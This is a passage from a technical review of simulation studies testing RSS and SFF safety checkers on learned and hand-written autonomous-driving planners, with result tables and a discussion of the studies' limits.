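Few researchers have tested these checkers on learned planners. Two studies give detailed results for RSS, almost entirely from simulation. At least two more combine RSS with reinforcement learning, in which a planner learns from rewards by trial and error. There seem to be no comparable tests of SFF. Most other experiments put a checker on a hand-written planner or use the rules to judge test drives.

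### Agents trained without the checker

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues added an RSS checker to neural networks supplied for a case study at the ABZ 2025 conference. The networks drove on a simulated highway and, once or twice a second, chose an action such as speeding up, slowing down or changing lane. There were two kinds of network, one trained with rewards for speed and penalties for collisions, and the other with rewards for colliding.

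The checker made the car slow down whenever the gap to the car in front fell to the RSS distance. Its response time was the interval between decisions, either 1 s or 0.5 s. A stricter version always used the distance for a car at top speed behind a stationary one. Other versions also made the car speed up when the gap was large and move right when the lane on that side looked free. The table shows the results with one decision a second, for 50 runs of up to 100 seconds each.

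| Agent and road | Checker | Crashes | Average distance | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one lane | None | 0 | 0.97 km | – |
| Ordinary, one lane | RSS distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| Ordinary, one lane | Stricter distance | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| Ordinary, one lane | RSS distance, speeding up | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| Ordinary, three lanes | None | 4 | 1.97 km | – |
| Ordinary, three lanes | RSS distance, speeding up, keeping right | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
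| Trained to crash, one lane | None | 50 | 0.08 km | – |
| Trained to crash, one lane | RSS distance | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| Trained to crash, three lanes | None | 50 | 0.35 km | – |
| Trained to crash, three lanes | RSS distance, speeding up, keeping right | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

Across both decision rates, the unchecked agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs and the checked agents in 1 of 800. But 200 of the 210 crashes came from agents trained to crash. The ordinary agent never crashed on the single-lane road even when unchecked, so the checker had no crashes to prevent there.

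In the most informative comparison, the ordinary agent on three lanes crashed in 10 of 100 runs without the checker and in none of 100 with it. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But it doesn't show the effect of the RSS rule alone, because the checker changed almost half of the agent's decisions, sometimes making it speed up or move right.

With the stricter distance, the car covered only 80 m in 100 seconds. The ordinary agent tended to slow to a stop when no car was in view, and the checker didn't intervene because there was no gap to measure. The stricter checker held the car back, which left it with no car in view early in the run. A checker can therefore push a learned planner into situations the planner handles badly, even when every intervention follows the rule.

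The one crash with the checker had a different cause. The simulator reports only the four nearest cars ahead, so in three lanes of traffic it can leave out a car in the ego vehicle's own lane. In this run, it reported such a car too late for the checker to prevent the crash. Another 50 runs with two decisions a second produced no crashes.

The checker covers only part of RSS. It ignores sideways distances and switches off during lane changes. It also treats the right lane as free if it detects no car ahead there, without checking for one coming up from behind. Bombarda and colleagues used a model checker, a program that searches for violations of a stated property, to verify that their rules always slow the car when the gap is too small. This doesn't prove that the car avoids collisions.

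The checker took up to about 30 milliseconds per decision on a laptop processor. That is a small part of a half-second cycle, but it would be almost a third of the 100-millisecond cycle of a planner such as Alpamayo-R1.

### Training with the checker switched on

He, Huang and Lv (2024), in *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, used RSS during training as well as testing. Their planner also chooses among five actions: speeding up, slowing down, holding its speed and changing lane to either side. A mask based on RSS sets the probability of some actions to zero before the planner picks one:

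- accelerating, if the gap to the car in front is too small;
- slowing down, if the gap to the car behind is too small;
- changing lane, if the gap to the car ahead or behind in that lane is too small.

For lane changes, the mask multiplies the safe distance by a factor above one because the gap may shrink during the manoeuvre. The distance itself comes from the RSS variant in *Vision Zero* that limits how quickly braking builds up.

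When a car is too close to the one in front, RSS's proper response requires it to brake, but the mask only stops it from accelerating. If the car behind is also too close, the mask forbids braking, whereas RSS lets it brake at up to the assumed maximum rate. If both neighbouring lanes are blocked as well, the car can only hold its speed, which could cause the collision that RSS is meant to prevent.

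He and colleagues trained five copies of the planner from different random starting points in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They tested them in light, normal and heavy motorway traffic, with and without an opponent that distorted the planner's inputs. The masked planner caused no collisions in any of these tests, but four other reinforcement-learning planners without a mask did. The masked planner also succeeded every time at joining a busy motorway from a slip road, a task none of the planners had trained on. Without distorted inputs, its average speed was 32% to 63% higher than the others'.

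These comparisons don't show how much the mask contributed, because none includes the same planner without the mask. The masked planner had also trained against distorted inputs. One of the unmasked planners had similar training, and distortion raised its collisions in normal traffic by 6%, compared with 1,379% for the worst-affected planner. In the merging test with distorted inputs, the similarly trained planner's success rate was one percentage point below the masked planner's. Training against distortion may therefore account for much of the masked planner's advantage.

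The team also ran the planner on a small robot car in an 8 m by 8 m laboratory space. Each run lasted about five seconds. The masked planner drove straight even with distorted inputs, while several other planners turned off course. The space had no other vehicles or obstacles, so the test could not show whether the mask prevents collisions.

Neither study tested whether a planner trained with a checker drives well without it, and there is reason to doubt that it would. The mask blocks certain actions throughout training, so the planner gets no direct evidence that they are bad and might choose them if a fault disabled the mask. A simple test would be to train the planner with the mask and then compare its collisions with the mask on and off.

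If RSS were used in the reward instead, the planner could try a dangerous action, lose reward and learn to avoid it, but nothing would stop it from choosing that action later. Suk and colleagues suggest rewarding a planner according to SFF's safety potential, but leave this to future work. *Reliable safety decision-making for autonomous vehicles* (Niu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) embeds an RSS-based safeguard in reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues cite work by Hu and colleagues that combines RSS and lane-change models with reinforcement learning.

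### Planners that work from camera images

The planners in both detailed studies received the positions and speeds of nearby cars as numbers instead of camera images. The available tests of end-to-end planners use checkers other than RSS and SFF.

This work is new. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, claims the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in realistic driving simulators. Shielding adds a safety layer that blocks a learning system's dangerous actions.

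*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a correction layer to VAD, an end-to-end planner. The layer tests trajectories for collisions using boxes drawn around the vehicles. On 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97. The corrected planner also drove further, so the collision rate fell more, from 8.19 per kilometre to 5.62, which is still about one every 180 m.

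An experiment on 36 of these routes shows the downside of caution. The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one part.

| Version | Collisions | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 | 22 |
| No collision test | 17 | 20 |
| No reward for making progress | 2 | 15 |
| No layer for carrying out the plan smoothly | 16 | 22 |

Without the reward for progress, the car had a fifth as many collisions but finished a third fewer routes. Counting collisions alone would make that version look best. The smoothing layer reduced jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, by a quarter. These results suggest that a correction layer can help a learned planner, but they provide little evidence about the distances that RSS or SFF would require.

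### Hand-written planners

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compared an RSS safeguard with a learned one. Both safeguards checked the Gipps model, a hand-written formula for following another car, rather than a learned planner. They could brake but not steer. The tests simulated a three-lane motorway with aggressive drivers who aimed to follow 0.3 to 0.5 seconds behind the car in front.

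| Result | RSS safeguard | Learned safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 7,193 km | 7,206 km |
| Collisions | 61 | 54 |
| Hard braking events | 666 | 420 |
| Average speed | 56.2 km/h | 59.3 km/h |

The difference of seven collisions could be chance. The much larger difference in hard braking suggests that the RSS safeguard often braked unnecessarily. But the learned safeguard predicted traffic with the same driver models that controlled the simulated cars, and only had to estimate each driver's settings. It would not have this advantage on a real road. Cao and colleagues didn't run the planner without a safeguard, so the results don't show how many collisions RSS prevented.

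Lin and colleagues' planner, eRSS-RAMP, isn't learned either. It treats other vehicles as sources of a repulsive force and plans a smooth S-shaped path between them. RSS distances set how far each force reaches and limit where the path may go. A separate module restricts the steering, throttle and brake commands if the car breaks a rule.

When the ego vehicle merges ahead of another car, eRSS-RAMP assumes that the other car accelerates as hard as it can for the first half of the lane change. If the lane change takes four seconds, both cars start at the same speed, and the other car can accelerate at 2 m/s², it gains 4 m in the first two seconds. The ego vehicle therefore has to start at least 4 m plus the RSS distance ahead. In MATLAB simulations, the planner reduced merging time by 73.5% and merging length by 53%. These results are for the whole planner, including its path generator, so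 they do not measure the effect of adding RSS to an existing planner.

Suk and colleagues' reimplementation of SFF learns the claimed sets but not the driving policy. The safety potential guides the policy's driving at all times, so there is no separate checker. They compared it with CARLA's autopilot and CARLA's version of RSS, in traffic where other cars sometimes ignored their surroundings and the traffic lights. They averaged each figure over 50 runs.

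| Other drivers' aggression | Driving policy | Destinations reached | Time steps without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Autopilot | 0.92 | 1,690 |
| None | RSS | 0.30 | 2,115 |
| None | SFF | 1.40 | 2,495 |
| High | Autopilot | 0.52 | 1,332 |
| High | RSS | 0.44 | 2,594 |
| High | SFF | 1.00 | 1,886 |

SFF reached more destinations at every level of aggression, while RSS went longer without an accident whenever other drivers were aggressive. Part of the RSS result may come from driving less, which gives a car fewer chances to hit anything. CARLA's rough conversion of RSS limits into pedal and steering commands may also have limited its performance. RSS did better with highly aggressive traffic than with none, which suggests that chance or the choice of routes affected the figures considerably.

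### Using RSS to find faults

Researchers were already using RSS to judge vehicles in tests before most of these experiments. Adaptive stress testing uses a simulator to search for the most likely ways a vehicle can fail. The search often finds crashes that the vehicle couldn't have avoided, such as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car, and engineers learn little from these.

*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) used RSS to decide which collisions to count. The test vehicle followed a hand-written driving model and approached a pedestrian crossing. A reinforcement-learning program controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, and received a reward for causing a collision. Under the modified reward, a collision counted only if the car had broken its RSS limits for more than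 a set share of the time.

Researchers drew 1,000 attempts from each version of the search. In the original search, which did not use RSS, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In the modified search, which used RSS, the car broke the RSS limits in every recorded collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one example from the original search, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it was slowing down. In one from the modified search, sensor errors made the car drive into a pedestrian without stopping.

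Corso and colleagues set the response time to zero because the simulated car had no delay, and they set both longitudinal braking limits to 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²). They say a car is at fault under RSS only once a collision is imminent. Their search would therefore tend to miss cases where a car approaches a crossing too fast but responds properly at the end.

*Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) applies the same idea to selecting tests. In one of 1,000 randomly generated tests, the ego vehicle drove between two others and broke the sideways rule with the car on its left. The program kept that test as useful for checking the vehicle's controller.

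NVIDIA has built tools to test SFF itself. Vorbach's poster *Safety Forcefield Verification* describes one that delays the safety procedure by a set time when SFF calls for it. If everyone still stops without a collision, SFF may have intervened too early. The poster gives no figures for how often this happened, but says that SFF's real-world robustness "must be quantified".

### What the simulations can show

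If the proof's assumptions held, meaning that every road user obeyed the limits and the checker had correct information, a collision would reveal an error in the checker. Otherwise it might not. None of the experiments clearly found such an error.

The crash in Bombarda and colleagues' test falls outside the assumptions because the checker didn't know about the car ahead. Cao and colleagues attribute collisions in their test to drivers who cut in suddenly and then braked hard, which also breaks the assumption that others respond properly. But their safeguard omitted the sideways rules and the duty to evade, and a fuller version of RSS might have avoided some of these collisions by braking earlier. Suk and colleagues don't separate accidents by cause, but engineers could do so using Corso and colleagues' method of replaying each crash and checking who broke which limit.

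Simulated drivers can also be too easy to predict. In the tests by He and colleagues, the other cars followed a standard formula for keeping their distance. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* tested its RSS rule for junctions against a crossing car that kept one of eight fixed accelerations throughout each run. It found no collisions when the rule was satisfied, and some cases that broke the rule but were safe in all eight runs. None of the runs included a driver who speeds up and then brakes, although the formal proof is meant to cover this.

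The choice of parameters can also favour the checker. Cao and colleagues assumed that the car in front would brake at no more than 4 m/s², and their simulator held every car to that limit. If the safeguard's response time was the simulation's 0.75-second time step, its safe distance for two cars travelling at 30 m/s was 30.9 m. If the front car could brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would be 87.2 m.

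Most of the tests also gave the checker accurate positions and speeds, so they provide little evidence about the perception errors that are likely to matter most in practice. The amount of driving is small as well. The 800 checked runs by Bombarda and colleagues total about 22 hours, far too little to measure how often rare accidents happen.

### Evidence from the road

No company appears to have published road data that isolate the effect of RSS or SFF. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that preventive braking based on RSS would eliminate roughly 99% of front-to-rear crashes. The estimate is for human drivers with a braking aid and is based on reasoning about what existing sensors can detect. Waymo's crash statistics come from real driving, but they cover its whole system, so they don't isolate the effect of any single part.

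Isolating a checker's effect is difficult because a veto changes what happens next. If a checker rejects a lane change and no crash follows, nobody knows whether the lane change would have caused one. A company could replay each rejected proposal in simulation, but the result would depend on how the simulated drivers react. It could also run a checker on the road without letting it intervene, while a human driver supervises. That would show how often the checker rejects ordinary driving and whether it does so before the driver has to take over.
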